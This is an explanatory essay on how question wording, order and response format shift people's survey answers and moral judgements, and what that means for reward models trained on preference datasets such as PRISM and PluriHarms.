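Zaller and Feldman's evidence from people's own reasons is less conclusive. The reasons people listed right after answering correlated closely with their answers, at 0.7 on average, but people may list reasons that justify what they have just said. The correlation averaged about 0.4 for reasons listed beforehand. Zaller and Feldman acknowledge that such correlations do not prove that the reasons caused the answers. Zaller later accepted that a fuller version of the model overlooks some attitudes that are harder to shape.

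According to **query theory**, the order in which people think of reasons also affects their answers. The psychologists Eric Johnson, Gerald Häubl and Anat Keinan developed it to explain why people ask more for something they own than they would pay to buy it. They propose that people ask themselves a series of questions, and that the first brings up the most reasons because answering it makes answers to later questions harder to recall. Owners first think of reasons to keep the thing, while buyers first think of reasons to do without it. When experimenters had people start with the other question, the gap between the prices shrank or disappeared. Because the experimenters changed the order, this is better evidence of cause than a list of reasons collected after people answer.

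*Risky choice frames shift the structure and emotional valence of internal arguments* applies the theory to the disease problem. Participants who read about lives saved listed arguments for the sure programme earlier and more often than those who read about deaths, and a statistical analysis linked this difference to the difference between the two groups' choices.

### Agreeing with a statement and its opposite

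Some people tend to agree with a statement whatever it says, because agreeing is easier or more polite than disagreeing. This tendency is called **acquiescence**. To measure it, researchers give one group a statement and another group its negation. If nobody acquiesces, the share who accept the statement should match the share who reject the negation.

Cruz, Bouyamourn and Ornstein (2026), in *Survey Quality and Acquiescence Bias*, repeated an experiment of this kind by the political scientists Seth Hill and Molly Roberts. Respondents judged claims about American election campaigns, such as that Pope Francis endorsed Donald Trump, or the negations of those claims. On the survey platform that Hill and Roberts had used, apparent belief in the claims averaged 56% when respondents read the claims and 44% when they read the negations, with "not sure" counted as half a yes. Acquiescence alone therefore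 turned a minority into a majority. On a better panel, the figures were 52% and 47%.

Much of the difference between the panels may come from respondents who paid no attention or lied about themselves. On the first platform, respondents who reported a postgraduate degree seemed the most likely to acquiesce, which contradicts decades of survey research. On the better panel, where Cruz and colleagues could check reported education against the company's records, education made no difference. The first platform's result persisted, though more weakly, among respondents who passed every attention check, so organisers cannot rely on such checks to remove inattentive or dishonest respondents.

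Acquiescence is a particular risk when participants vote on statements, as they do in drafting some collective constitutions. It matters much less when people choose between two options, because there is no statement to agree with.

### Telling the explanations apart

An organiser can tell the explanations apart by giving different groups the two wordings of the library plan and the negation of one of them, then asking the same people the first question again a month later. The table shows what would happen in three imaginary towns. In the first, everyone guesses. In the second, 30% agree with anything, while the rest hold firm opinions and are evenly divided. In the third, everyone answers by the majority of three considerations, as in the example above.

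| Town | Agree: "serve readers" | Agree: "librarians work" | Agree: "not serve readers" | Same answer a month later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guessing | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Acquiescence | 65% | 65% | 65% | 100% |
| Construction | 65% | 35% | 35% | 54% |

The organiser could not tell the second town from the third using only the first wording. Adding the other wording separates them, because only people who construct their answers shift in the direction that the wording suggests. The organiser can detect acquiescence by negating the question, since 65% of people cannot sincerely want the library to serve readers on Sundays while 65% want it not to. Guessers need not split evenly, since they may, for instance, favour whichever answer comes first, but their split will be the same under both wordings.

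Ghafouri and colleagues sort annotators' answers into four classes. They recommend repeating questions to detect non-attitudes and rewording them to detect constructed preferences. The last column gives reason to be cautious about the repetition test, because people who construct their answers can be almost indistinguishable from guessers when asked the same question twice. An organiser who discarded everyone whose answer changed would discard many people who have thought about both sides.

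Real towns contain a mix of people who answer in different ways. If half the residents guess and the other half construct their answers, the two wordings produce 57.5% and 42.5%, so a modest gap can hide a large effect on some residents. The negated wording can also mislead if it brings new considerations to mind or sounds harsher, as "forbid" does. A directional shift can also come from information leakage, especially if residents don't know that the wording was chosen at random.

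A guess carries no information about the guesser's values. Guesses also make the public look more evenly divided than it is. If 70% of people guess and split evenly, while those with an opinion split 60 to 40, the survey result will be 53 to 47. The majority opinion still leads, but by 6 points instead of 20.

A yes from someone who agrees with everything doesn't reveal their view, but the organiser can correct for acquiescence in the total. The 65% who accept the statement and the 65% who accept its negation add up to 130%, and the extra 30% are the people who agree with both. Removing them leaves 35% on each side, so the organiser knows that the town is evenly divided, but not whether any particular yes was sincere.

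A constructed answer carries some information. The resident who agrees with the "serve readers" wording really does value the convenience, and rejects the "librarians work" wording out of real concern for the staff, but neither answer shows how the resident would weigh one against the other. How easily an answer flips is also informative. Suppose another resident holds nine considerations for Sunday opening and one against, and the two wordings shift the odds of recalling a favourable one by the same proportion as before. This resident would agree 99% of the time under the first wording and 94% under the second. Answers flip most easily when people's reasons are close to balanced, and a survey that uses only one wording will count these people as supporters or opponents like everyone else.

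## Whether moral judgements depend on wording

Preference reversals about bets and prices may not carry over to questions about how an AI system should behave. Few people have a firm view of what a 33% chance of winning $16 is worth, so their answers unsurprisingly depend on how someone asks. Questions about AI behaviour are often moral, and people might hold their moral views more firmly.

### Saving five or killing one

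In the trolley problem, a runaway trolley is heading for five workmen. Someone can pull a lever to send it onto a side track, where it will kill one person instead. In *Influence of wording and framing effects on moral intuitions*, Petrinovich and O'Neill (1996) gave people dilemmas of this kind, in which one set of people or another had to die. Half the participants read versions phrased in terms of killing, and half read versions with the same outcomes phrased in terms of saving. The wording strongly influenced their answers, and more people agreed with pulling the lever when the question mentioned saving the five than when it mentioned killing the one.

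Petrinovich and O'Neill also varied the order of the dilemmas. Order affected the answers in a series containing only one kind of dilemma, but had no major effect in two other series. They concluded that such effects are not always large and do not always appear.

In the disease problem, readers may have to guess at the half of the outcome that the description leaves out. Horvath and Wiegmann, in *Intuitive Expertise in Moral Judgments*, describe an experiment without that weakness. Carl, standing on a pier, sees a shark heading for five swimmers. He can lure it away by making a noise, but it would then kill a fisherman swimming in between. Participants rated the claim that Carl should make the noise. One version of the claim said this would result in "the five swimmers being saved", and the other said it would result in "the fisherman being killed". All participants had already read that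 the noise would do both. The wording still made a significant difference to laypeople's ratings, but not to moral philosophers' ratings.

One reader of their post suggested that talk of killing hints at an intention to kill, which would make the two claims different in substance. One of the researchers replied that nothing in the story suggests Carl wants the fisherman dead, so anyone who infers this has misread the case.

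Moral judgements also depend on the word people use to give their verdict. In *Wording effects in moral judgments*, online participants judged 15 stories using one of four adjectives. They were more likely to call an act "wrong" or "inappropriate" than "forbidden" or "blameworthy", so an organiser can't treat the four as interchangeable. The result doesn't show that anyone was inconsistent, since the adjectives differ in meaning and an act can be wrong without anyone having forbidden it.

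Moral judgements can also depend on the method of asking. In *Moral preference reversals*, Sager reports six studies with a total of 719 participants. One comparison was between killing a person directly to save many others and killing a person indirectly to save a few. Participants rated the direct killing as worse when they judged each act separately, but rated the indirect killing as worse when they judged the two side by side. This is a procedure reversal like the one with the casino bets, but it involves no prices.

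### Testing professional philosophers

Schwitzgebel and Cushman (2012), in *Expertise in Moral Reasoning?*, found that the order of trolley cases swayed philosophers' judgements about as much as those of two comparison groups, although philosophers should be the most likely to have settled views on such cases. The order also affected which principles philosophers endorsed. According to the doctrine of double effect, killing someone as a means of saving others is worse than killing someone as a side effect of saving them. Of the philosophers who first saw side-effect cases, such as the lever case, 62% endorsed the doctrine, compared with 46% of those who first saw cases of killing as a means. The effect on principles is doubtful, because a larger experiment by the same researchers found no such difference among philosophers.

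The larger experiment, reported in *Philosophers' biased judgments persist despite training, expertise and reflection* (Schwitzgebel and Cushman, 2015), also tested wording. Its participants were 497 people with graduate degrees in philosophy and 921 with graduate degrees in other subjects. Participants read about a disease expected to kill 800 people or a nuclear meltdown expected to kill 600, and chose between a sure programme and a gamble. The table gives their answers to the first scenario they saw.

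| Group | Gamble, "saved" wording | Gamble, "die" wording | Smallest share who would switch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Philosophers | 32% | 79% | 47% |
| Other academics | 43% | 83% | 40% |

The philosophers' gap is close to the 50 points that Tversky and Kahneman found among students. Schwitzgebel and Cushman asked half the participants to consider arguments on both sides and other ways of describing the case, and made them wait 15 seconds before answering. These participants took longer (a median of 77 seconds on the first scenario, compared with 45), but the wording affected them just as much. The effect was no smaller among philosophers who said they already knew about framing effects, were experts on them, or already had a stable opinion.

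The comparison with the experts is the weakest part of this evidence, because only 13% of the philosophers claimed that expertise. Half a minute of extra thought, alone at a screen, is also a mild treatment. The result shows that telling people to reflect is not enough, but a long discussion might still help.

Each participant then read the other scenario in the opposite wording. Their answers shifted towards the choice that the first wording had encouraged. Schwitzgebel and Cushman take this as evidence against Mandel's explanation. If people chose the sure programme because they read "200 will be saved" as "at least 200", they should read it the same way when it comes second.

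### What the pooled experiments show

McDonald, Graves and colleagues (2021), in *Valence framing effects on moral judgments*, combined 146 experiments, with 49,564 participants in total, that described the same moral options in positive terms, such as lives saved, or negative terms, such as lives lost. In experiments that gave the two wordings to different groups, the effect averaged 0.50 standard deviations (*d*). If opinion is otherwise evenly divided, that corresponds to about 60% support under one wording and 40% under the other.

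The published average is probably too high, because small studies that find little often go unpublished. The smaller studies reported larger effects, and many results lay right at the usual threshold for statistical significance. McDonald and colleagues applied a standard correction, which adds imaginary missing studies until the results are symmetrical around the average. It added 93 studies and reduced *d* to 0.22, or about 54% against 46%. An effect of that size could overturn only a narrow majority. The correction assumes that missing studies caused the whole imbalance, so the true figure could be higher or lower.

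Most of these results come from a single story. Of the 243 effects that McDonald and colleagues compared by scenario, 116 used the original disease problem and 91 used a version with altered details, such as a different catastrophe. That leaves only 36 from unrelated scenarios. The average was 0.46 for everything except the original problem, and 0.53 for the altered versions. If every effect counted equally, the average for the 36 would be:

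(127 × 0.46 − 91 × 0.53) / 36 ≈ 0.28

This figure is rough because the published averages give more weight to more precise studies, and it is not corrected for unpublished studies. It suggests that wording affects answers to most moral questions less than it affects answers to the disease problem.

The disease problem also may not ask for a moral judgement. McDonald and colleagues set out to exclude studies that asked only for a choice or a preference, but the problem asks which programme people would favour. Schwitzgebel and Cushman consider it moral because other people's lives are at stake. That seems right, but someone who chooses one programme hasn't said that the other would be wrong.

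### Does framing make moral intuitions unreliable?

One of the meta-analysis's authors, the philosopher Walter Sinnott-Armstrong, had earlier used framing effects to attack a theory of how people can know what is right. A moral intuition, in this debate, is a moral belief that a person holds without inferring it from other beliefs. Moral intuitionists think that such a belief can be justified without support from an argument. Sinnott-Armstrong disputed this in *Framing moral intuitions* (2008). The argument runs roughly as follows:

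1. If people form moral intuitions in circumstances where those intuitions are unreliable, and they ought to know this, then the intuitions need support from other beliefs.
2. Wherever framing can sway a moral intuition, the intuition is unreliable.
3. Framing can sway people's moral intuitions across a wide range of circumstances.
4. People ought to know this.
5. So in those circumstances, moral intuitions need support from other beliefs.

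If a person would call pulling the lever right under one description and wrong under an equivalent one, at least one of those judgements must be mistaken. This follows even if nobody knows whether pulling the lever is right.

Demaree-Cotton (2014), in *Do Framing Effects Make Moral Intuitions Unreliable?*, accepts the first premise but challenges the second. Eyesight also sometimes misleads people, but they are still entitled to believe most of what they see. That entitlement depends on how likely an error is, and Sinnott-Armstrong had suggested that a 45% chance is too high.

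Demaree-Cotton estimates that chance by subtracting one group's result from the other's. In one experiment, participants judged a man who lies about a defect in the car he is selling. Lying to a friend was rated worse than lying to a stranger by 88% of those who read about the stranger first and 66% of those who read about the friend first. Demaree-Cotton infers that 22% of people would have judged differently in the other order and 78% would not. Across a range of studies, the share who would not have changed averaged about 80%. Demaree-Cotton is inclined to think this is high enough for an intuition to be justified unless something else counts against it.

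But subtraction gives only the minimum share of people who would change their judgement, and McDonald and colleagues criticise Demaree-Cotton for treating it as the actual share. In the car experiment, up to 34% could have changed in one direction and up to 12% in the other, so the total could be from 22% to 46%.

Demaree-Cotton's average is also weak evidence about wording, because nearly all the studies behind it varied the order of the cases. Four results compare a story about "you" with one about a named person, a difference that Demaree-Cotton thinks may be morally relevant. Demaree-Cotton excluded the disease problem and Petrinovich and O'Neill's experiment on the grounds that neither asked specifically for moral judgements.

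Both sides also need to distinguish the chance that a judgement would change from the chance that it is wrong. Suppose a share *f* of people would give opposite judgements under two wordings, and that each wording is equally common. Each of these people is right under one wording and wrong under the other, so their reversals produce an error rate of *f*/2. That rate is between 11% and 23% in the car experiment, and between 25% and 47% in Tversky and Kahneman's disease problem, where between 50% and 94% of people would switch. Only the very top of the second range exceeds Sinnott-Armstrong's 45%. People who never switch may also be wrong, but a framing experiment can't detect that.

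On these figures, a single framing effect will rarely make an intuition as unreliable as Sinnott-Armstrong's example, but several together might. If three independent influences each had a 20% chance of changing a judgement, the chance of at least one changing it would be 1 − 0.8³, or about 49%. Demaree-Cotton acknowledges this possibility but knew of no research on how such influences combine. McDonald and colleagues add that even a little unreliability may be too much when mistakes have serious consequences. This reply is somewhat persuasive when survey answers are being turned into rules for a widely used AI system. Sinnott-Armstrong's conclusion is also fairly modest, since it is only that people need some further support for their intuitions.

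Some judgements are much steadier than others. Schwitzgebel and Cushman's participants rated acts from 1 (extremely good) to 7 (extremely bad). Changing the order of the scenarios moved the average rating for pulling the lever from 3.2 to 4.2, but moved the rating for pushing a man in front of the trolley by only 0.3. Demaree-Cotton predicts that everyday moral convictions will be steadier than judgements about unusual dilemmas. Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong tested four kinds of moral framing effect by giving the same people both versions, and concluded that their results strengthen the case against the reliability of some moral judgements.

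The reasons behind a judgement may be less affected by wording than the judgement itself. Dabbagh, in *Intuitions about moral relevance*, discusses a study in which framing did not affect which features of a case people considered morally relevant. However, *Reliable but not home free?* (2016) notes that framing can change how strongly people hold a judgement even when the judgement stays the same. Such a change would affect answers to a survey that asks how much people agree, but would not show up in answers to a yes-or-no question.

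### The option missing from the Moral Machine

The best-known collection of moral judgements for machines is the Moral Machine, an online survey that Awad and colleagues published in 2018. Respondents chose what a self-driving car should do when it must harm either its passengers or pedestrians. The scenarios varied in who would be harmed and whether the car would have to change course. As Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues (2025) note in *Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?*, other researchers used the answers to train models that predict moral judgements.

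Each scenario offered only two outcomes. In 2020, the psychologists Yochanan Bigman and Kurt Gray reported that the answers change when people can also choose to have the car treat the lives equally. Many people chose that option, although the original survey had seemed to show that people wanted cars to favour some lives over others.

Both results can be accurate. Suppose, as an invented example, that 80 people in 100 want a car to ignore age, and the other 20 want it to spare a child before an adult. If the survey makes them choose between a child and an adult, the 80 have to pick one. If they split evenly, 60 people choose to spare the child and 40 the adult, and an analyst might report that the public wants cars to favour the young. If most of the 80 feel that a child's death is slightly worse, the majority for the child is larger. Either way, the survey would not reveal that four people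 in five reject choosing by age.

Bigman and Gray changed the options as well as the words, so their finding is not a framing reversal and doesn't show that moral judgements depend on wording. Someone can pick the child when there are two options and equal treatment when there are three without contradicting themselves. It would be stranger if adding the third option led people to switch from the child to the adult. The finding does show that an answer to a forced choice may be a tie-breaker, and that a developer shouldn't read it as a principle.

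The finding also does not settle what the car should do. It might treat lives equally by choosing at random or by always staying in its lane, and people drawn to the word "equally" may disagree about which. Describing the option as "ignore age" or "choose at random" would test whether its popularity depends on the name.

### Asking the same question again

Some people would change their answers if asked the same question twice in the same words. When researchers give the same people two wordings, answers have to change more often than this baseline rate to show a wording effect. Several studies of kidney allocation provide an estimate of the baseline rate.

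Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024), in *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, recruited 30 people for one study and 82 for another. Participants chose which of two patients should receive the only available kidney. They made 60 such choices in each of up to ten sessions over two weeks, and six pairs of patients came up in every session, with the layout shuffled. Two of the repeated pairs from the second study were:

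| | Easy pair, patient A | Easy pair, patient B | Hard pair, patient A | Hard pair, patient B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Years of life gained | 20 | 10 | 25 | 20 |
| Elderly dependents | 1 | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| Years on waiting list | 5 | 5 | 5 | 7 |
| Weekly work hours afterwards | 30 | 0 | 10 | 30 |
| Weight | Overweight | Morbidly obese | Normal | Overweight |
| Share of answers | 99.7% | 0.3% | 63.2% | 36.8% |

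Participants gave their own usual answer 99.6% of the time on the easy pair and 85.8% of the time on the hard pair. Across both studies, they departed from their usual answer to disputed pairs about 10–18% of the time. Careless clicks explain little of this, because participants in the second study had to confirm each choice, and for the repeated pairs they went back to change it less than 2% of the time. Boerstler and colleagues also cite an earlier study of dilemmas like the trolley problem, in which 8–20% of participants reversed their judgement when asked again.

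In *Moral Change or Noise?*, Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025) ran a larger version. They analysed answers from 404 people who completed at least three sessions, about two days apart on average, and judged six repeated pairs twice in each session. On average, participants departed from their usual answer 6–20% of the time, depending on the pair. They did so more often when the advantages were more evenly divided between the patients.

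These percentages understate how often two answers will disagree. If someone gives their usual answer 80% of the time, and each answer is independent of the last, two of their answers will differ 2 × 0.8 × 0.2 = 32% of the time. An experimenter who asks such people a hard question in two different wordings should therefore expect nearly a third to switch, even if the wording has no effect.

Which way people switch helps to distinguish a wording effect from random switching, which should be about equally common in both directions. Among LeBoeuf and Shafir's students, three times as many switched in the predicted direction as in the opposite one. Random switching also can't explain the 47-point gap among philosophers, because it would tend to cancel out within each randomly assigned group.

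The kidney figures are only a rough baseline for other topics. They may be too high even for kidney questions, because the shuffled layout could have changed some answers. The 404 people were a third of the 1,227 who passed the attention checks, and those who kept coming back may have been steadier or more careful than the rest.

People who give unstable answers are also harder for an AI model to predict. Keswani and colleagues compared participants who were relatively unstable, both in their repeated answers and in the decision rules fitted to each session, with those who were stable in both respects. Models trained on one person's choices had an error rate up to 16 percentage points higher for the unstable group. A language model trained on everyone's choices together had an error rate 5 points higher for that group, although it made more errors than the single-person models for every group.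 Some of the extra error is unavoidable, because even a model that always predicts a person's usual answer will be wrong whenever that person departs from it.

A developer might want to ignore some changes in people's answers and follow others. Keswani and colleagues found that the more stable participants tended to rely on fewer features of the patients as the sessions went on. These participants may have been getting tired, which would make their earlier answers the better guide, or they may have been working out what mattered to them, which would favour the later ones. The researchers could not tell which explanation was right from the choices alone.

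In 2024, Keswani and colleagues interviewed 20 people in the United States about which of two patients should receive a kidney. Four changed their opinions during the interview. Six were unsure of their judgements, and some of them said that more information about the patients might change their decision. A dataset of their choices would have recorded only which patient they chose, without these changes or doubts.

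## Wording effects in preference datasets

Reward models learn from records like these, which reduce each judgement to a choice or a number. If the wording of the task affected the judgements, that effect carries over to the model to a degree that depends on the training calculations.

### From comparisons to a reward

A reward model assigns each response a number r, its reward. To learn these numbers from comparisons, developers commonly use the Bradley–Terry formula, which gives the probability that an annotator prefers response A to response B:

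P(A over B) = σ(r_A − r_B), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ˣ)

The function σ turns a difference between two rewards into a probability. Equal rewards give 50%, a difference of 1 gives 73%, and a difference of 3 gives 95%. The probability depends only on this difference, so adding 10 to every reward would not change it.

Training searches for the rewards that make the recorded choices most probable. In the version used by Bansal, Dang and Grover (2023), in *Peering Through Preferences*, each comparison costs the model −log σ(r_winner − r_loser). The cost is small if the model already put the winner well ahead and large if it put the loser ahead. When a share p of annotators choose A, the average cost is lowest if σ(r_A − r_B) equals p, which means that

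r_A − r_B = ln(p / (1 − p))

Suppose, as an invented example, that A is a vivid answer with one mistake and B is a dull answer with none. Some annotators read "Which response would you keep?" and others read "Which response would you throw out?" With only two responses, throwing one out means keeping the other. The first question makes people look for merits, and 70% keep A. The second makes them look for faults, and 70% throw A out, so only 30% prefer it. The reward model then learns the following:

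| Share of annotators who read "keep" | Share who prefer A | r_A − r_B |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 70% | 0.85 |
| 80% | 62% | 0.49 |
| 50% | 50% | 0 |
| 20% | 38% | −0.49 |
| 0% | 30% | −0.85 |

A model trained on an even mix of the two wordings learns that people have no preference. If 80% of the examples use the wording that leads people to choose A, the model learns that they prefer A. Whoever sets how often each wording appears therefore determines which preference the model learns.

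The mix of wordings matters less when both favour the same response. If A wins 70% of comparisons under one wording and p₂ under the other, the overall preference flips when the first wording's share is (50% − p₂) / (70% − p₂). With p₂ at 45%, A is ahead only if more than one annotator in five reads the first wording. If p₂ is above 50%, A is ahead whatever the mix.

Training can also make a model always choose a response that is only slightly preferred. Bansal and colleagues have a language model write 64 responses, then keep the one with the highest reward. If A and B were the top two candidates and A had the higher reward, this method would pick A whether the difference was 0.49 or 5.

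The blending in the table happens because the reward depends on the user's prompt and the response, not on the question the annotators read. If the wording of the user's prompt varies instead, the reward model can learn a separate reward for each version. An assistant trained on those rewards might then treat the same request differently depending on how the user phrased it.

### Scores and choices

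A developer who settles on one wording still has to decide whether to ask for scores or comparisons. Bansal and colleagues tested whether this choice matters. Thirteen workers on Mechanical Turk scored single responses from 1 to 7. Another 13 compared the same responses in pairs and could answer "equal". For each item, the researchers combined three workers' answers, then checked whether the response with the higher score had also won the comparison. Across 500 pairs, the two methods gave different results 59% of the time.

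Most of these differences were mild. In 45% of the pairs, one method produced a tie and the other a winner. The methods produced opposite winners in 14.2% of the pairs, or about a third of the pairs in which both produced a winner.

Different people did the two tasks, so even these reversals don't show that anyone contradicted themselves. People also disagreed within the same task. A fourth worker's comparison matched the verdict of the other three only 63% of the time, counting half a match when only one of the two was "equal".

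In a further test, annotators scored two responses side by side on the same scale of 1 to 7. The verdicts based on these scores differed from those based on the separate scores in 58% of the pairs. Perhaps seeing the responses together matters as much as choosing between them, as it did for Sager's moral judgements. Or both figures may be mostly noise. Repeating one method with new workers would help to distinguish these explanations.

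Bansal and colleagues also trained one reward model on scores and another on comparisons, both supplied by OpenAI's GPT-3.5-Turbo. Each reward model picked the best of 64 responses, and people judged the picks against responses from an older OpenAI model. When the judges compared responses directly, the comparison-trained model's picks won 45.1% of the time, the score-trained model's 39.2%, and random picks 33.9%. When the judges scored each response separately, the comparison-trained model lost its advantage. Its picks gained 4.3 points over random picks, while the score-trained model's gained 5. A developer who tested only with comparisons would therefore have thought the comparison-trained model clearly better.

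For *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024) recruited 1,500 people from 75 countries, who held 8,011 conversations with 21 language models. Up to four models answered each opening message, and the participant rated each answer on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect". The slider recorded a number from 1 to 100, which the participant didn't see. The conversation then continued with the highest-scoring model, which gave two responses in each later turn. Because the scores determined which model was chosen, PRISM cannot show whether scores and choices conflict.

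Kirk and colleagues chose scores partly because a developer can turn scores into rankings but not the reverse, and partly to record how strongly people felt. But in the opening turn, the response with the top score automatically became the participant's choice, so the scores and the choice could never conflict.

A developer who converts such scores into comparisons must also decide how large a gap counts as a preference. Kirk and colleagues suggest 5 to 10 points. Sana, Wu and Wells (2026), in *Democratic Preference Alignment via Sortition-Weighted RLHF*, count any gap, which gives them more data but, as they acknowledge, may add noise. Many gaps in PRISM are much larger than these thresholds. According to *Prediction-Powered Smoothing and Validation for Disaggregated AI Evaluation* (2026), participants rated the responses they chose 81.7 on average and the others 54.1.

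### One person, one response, several scores

Ghafouri and colleagues argue that developers have worked hard on combining people's judgements but have neglected to ask whether those judgements express preferences at all. To test this, they searched PRISM for annotators who had rated nearly the same thing more than once, using embeddings (lists of numbers that represent a text's meaning) to find similar prompts from the same person. They called a pair inconsistent if the two ratings differed by at least 15 points. Of 683 pairs, 136 (20%) were inconsistent.

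Only 65 of the 136 pairs had identical prompts and responses. In the rest, the annotator may have thought one response was better than the other. An appendix reports 43,933 pairs at the same similarity threshold, 55% of them inconsistent. A set that large probably includes different models' responses to the same prompt, which people ought to score differently. The paper's statement that a typical PRISM annotator gave conflicting scores on more than half of similar pairs seems to be based on this larger set.

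The best evidence comes from 44 cases in which the prompt, the response and the model were all the same. The gaps in these cases ranged from 15 to 90 points and averaged 35. Ghafouri and colleagues sorted them into four classes:

| Class | Cases | Example | Ratings by one person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-attitude | 25 (57%) | "Hello", answered with "Hi there! How can I help you today?" | 10, 50, 100 |
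| Constructed preference | 14 (32%) | A neutral answer on whether Kanye West is a good role model | 87, 54 |
| Measurement artefact, such as a misread response | 4 (9%) | A response that merely repeats the prompt | 47, 1 |
| Genuine but unsettled preference | 1 (2%) | Agreement that nobody who leads an insurrection can be a good person | 63, 85 |

The same person could reasonably find the role-model answer balanced on one occasion and evasive on another. It is much harder to think of a value that would explain someone rating a polite greeting 10, then 50, then 100.

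Ghafouri and colleagues relied heavily on this kind of reasoning to assign the classes. If they could think of no plausible preference about an exchange, they usually called the ratings non-attitudes. All 18 cases involving greetings, thanks and similar pleasantries went into that class, and none of the 18 involving opinions, values or creative tasks did. They take this pattern as evidence that the classes capture real distinctions, but we should expect a close match because they used the content to assign the classes. Converse, by contrast, inferred non-attitudes from the pattern of people's answers over time.

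The greeting ratings may also have an explanation other than non-attitudes. PRISM participants rated responses alongside others, so a plain greeting could earn 100 next to a garbled one and 50 next to a warmer one. Sana and colleagues compare PRISM scores only within a turn because they don't assume a 70 means the same in different turns. Some of the 44 cases may come from one screen, since after the opening turn both responses come from the same model and can be identical. The greeting rated three times must have appeared in at least two turns.

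The 44 cases also don't show how common such swings are, because Ghafouri and colleagues selected only cases with a gap of at least 15 points. Kirk and colleagues had looked at a different set of 44 cases, not selected for large gaps, in which one person rated identical responses. The median gap was 1 point and the mean was 5.8. Nearly all of those responses appeared side by side, so the small gaps show that people can place a slider accurately, but not that they would give the same score a week later.

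### One request in two wordings

Ghafouri and colleagues studied wording using *PluriHarms*, in which 100 annotators each rated the harmfulness of the same 150 prompts from 0 to 100. The example for 0 was a question about the weather, and the example for 100 was a request for help with child trafficking. Ghafouri and colleagues found seven pairs of prompts using a looser similarity threshold. They judged that three pairs made equivalent requests and that the prompts in the other four differed in harm.

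Across the three equivalent pairs, 16.7% of the paired ratings differed by more than 30 points:

| Topic of the pair | Average, first wording | Average, second wording | Annotators with a gap above 30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Education of Goldman Sachs executives | 6.2 | 6.2 | 5.0% |
| Reverse-engineering an app to find its weaknesses | 48.2 | 49.3 | 22.2% |
| Overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems | 79.6 | 64.7 | 24.2% |

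One annotator gave the first reactor prompt a rating of 100 and the second a rating of 0. Ghafouri and colleagues attribute such gaps to constructed preferences, which annotators form in response to surface wording.

The averages support that explanation for only one pair. If the wording of the app prompts had pushed people towards a harsher or milder view, the averages would differ by more than 1.1 points. Ratings must have risen about as much as they fell, which suggests random variation. If each rating varied randomly with a standard deviation of about 17 points, 22% of annotators would show a gap above 30 even if the wording had no effect. *PluriHarms* contains no repeated prompts, so nobody can measure the gaps that would have appeared with the wording unchanged and subtract them.

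The reactor pair does show a shift of 14.9 points, but the two prompts may not be equivalent. The first asks how to override the controls and raise reactivity rapidly while ignoring alarms. The second asks how to get the most power from the reactor while suppressing its automatic shutdown. A reader could take the first for sabotage and the second for a reckless attempt to produce more electricity. But someone who knows about reactors might worry more about suppressing the shutdown than about ignoring an alarm.

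The way *PluriHarms* was built adds to the doubt. A language model wrote 11 versions of each of 5,692 starting prompts, rising step by step from harmless to clearly harmful, and the dataset includes at most two versions of any one prompt. Two similar prompts in the dataset may therefore be versions that the model wrote to differ in harm.

Embeddings cannot settle whether two prompts are equivalent, because prompts that only share a topic can also have similar embeddings. In one of the seven pairs, one prompt is about winning the trust of children under 12 and the other is about winning the trust of teenagers aged 14 to 16. Even in the Goldman Sachs pair, one prompt is about executives in general and the other is about the chief executive, so the two are equivalent only in being harmless. Ghafouri and colleagues report that 36% of ratings across all seven pairs were inconsistent, meaning at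 least 15 points apart. More than half of these inconsistencies came from the four pairs that the researchers judged to differ in harm.

Those four pairs contain some evidence of unreliable answers. In 7.9% of cases, annotators rated the prompt that the researchers considered milder as more harmful, by over 15 points. One annotator gave 100 to a prompt about children tormenting a cat and 6 to a more graphic prompt about children injuring a cat over several days.

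Ghafouri and colleagues also ran a small survey in which 15 people rated two of the reworded pairs. The shift was statistically significant for only one pair. Only two participants (about 13%) had a gap of 15 points or more. This is hard to reconcile with the reported average shift of 17.7 points and standard deviation of 11.5, which imply shifts of about 26 and 10 points for the two pairs. If 13 people each moved by less than 15 points, an average of 26 would require the other two to move by about 96 points each. The survey adds little support either way.

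### Removing inconsistent annotators

When Ghafouri and colleagues removed inconsistent annotators, the majority verdict on harm flipped for 18.6% of prompts. Inconsistency here refers to how much an annotator's ratings vary across prompts on the same theme, not to how they change with rewording. To measure it, they grouped the *PluriHarms* prompts into themes, such as child harm or privacy, and calculated the variance of each annotator's ratings within a theme. They divided this by the variance they would expect from the same number of prompts drawn at random from that annotator's ratings. A ratio well below 1 counts as consistent.

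The half of annotators with the lower ratios gave harm ratings 13.2 points higher on average than the other half. To test how this could affect verdicts, the researchers repeatedly drew five annotators for each prompt and counted the prompt as harmful if most of them rated it above the midpoint. Compared with draws from all annotators, draws from the more consistent half changed the verdict on 17 prompts, and draws from the less consistent half changed it on 11.

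Seventeen prompts out of 150 would be 11.3%, not the published 18.6%. Adding the two counts gives 28 prompts, or 18.7%, which is close to the published figure, but a developer can't remove both halves of the annotators at once. The paper doesn't give the number of prompts behind its percentage, so the lower figure is safer.

Either figure is probably high for an ordinary dataset, because *PluriHarms* targeted borderline prompts, on which verdicts flip easily. It aimed to draw 64% of its prompts from the middle three of its 11 harm levels.

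A more serious problem is that the measure treats variation within a theme as inconsistency. The prompts were meant to range from harmless to harmful, so a careful annotator's ratings ought to vary. Someone who rates a mild question about theft 20 and a request for help with a burglary 90 will look less consistent than someone who rates both 90.

Strict annotators can also look consistent because ratings near the top of the scale have little room to vary. Suppose one annotator rates ten prompts 10, 20, 30 and so on up to 100, and a stricter annotator rates each prompt 30 points higher, up to the maximum of 100. If the five worst prompts form a theme, the first annotator's ratings for it run from 60 to 100, and the ratio of the variance within the theme to the variance across all ten prompts is 0.27. The stricter annotator rates the same five prompts 90, 100, 100, 100 and 100, which gives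 a ratio of 0.04. The stricter annotator seems seven times as consistent, even though the two ratios would be equal if the scale went higher.

If the five mildest prompts form a theme, the comparison reverses, with a ratio of 0.27 for the first annotator and 0.48 for the stricter one. So the scale's upper limit can explain the link between consistency and strictness only if most themes consist mainly of prompts strict annotators rate near the top. That seems likely for a theme such as child harm, but less so for privacy. Comparing annotators only on themes with ratings near the middle of the scale would show how much of the link remains.

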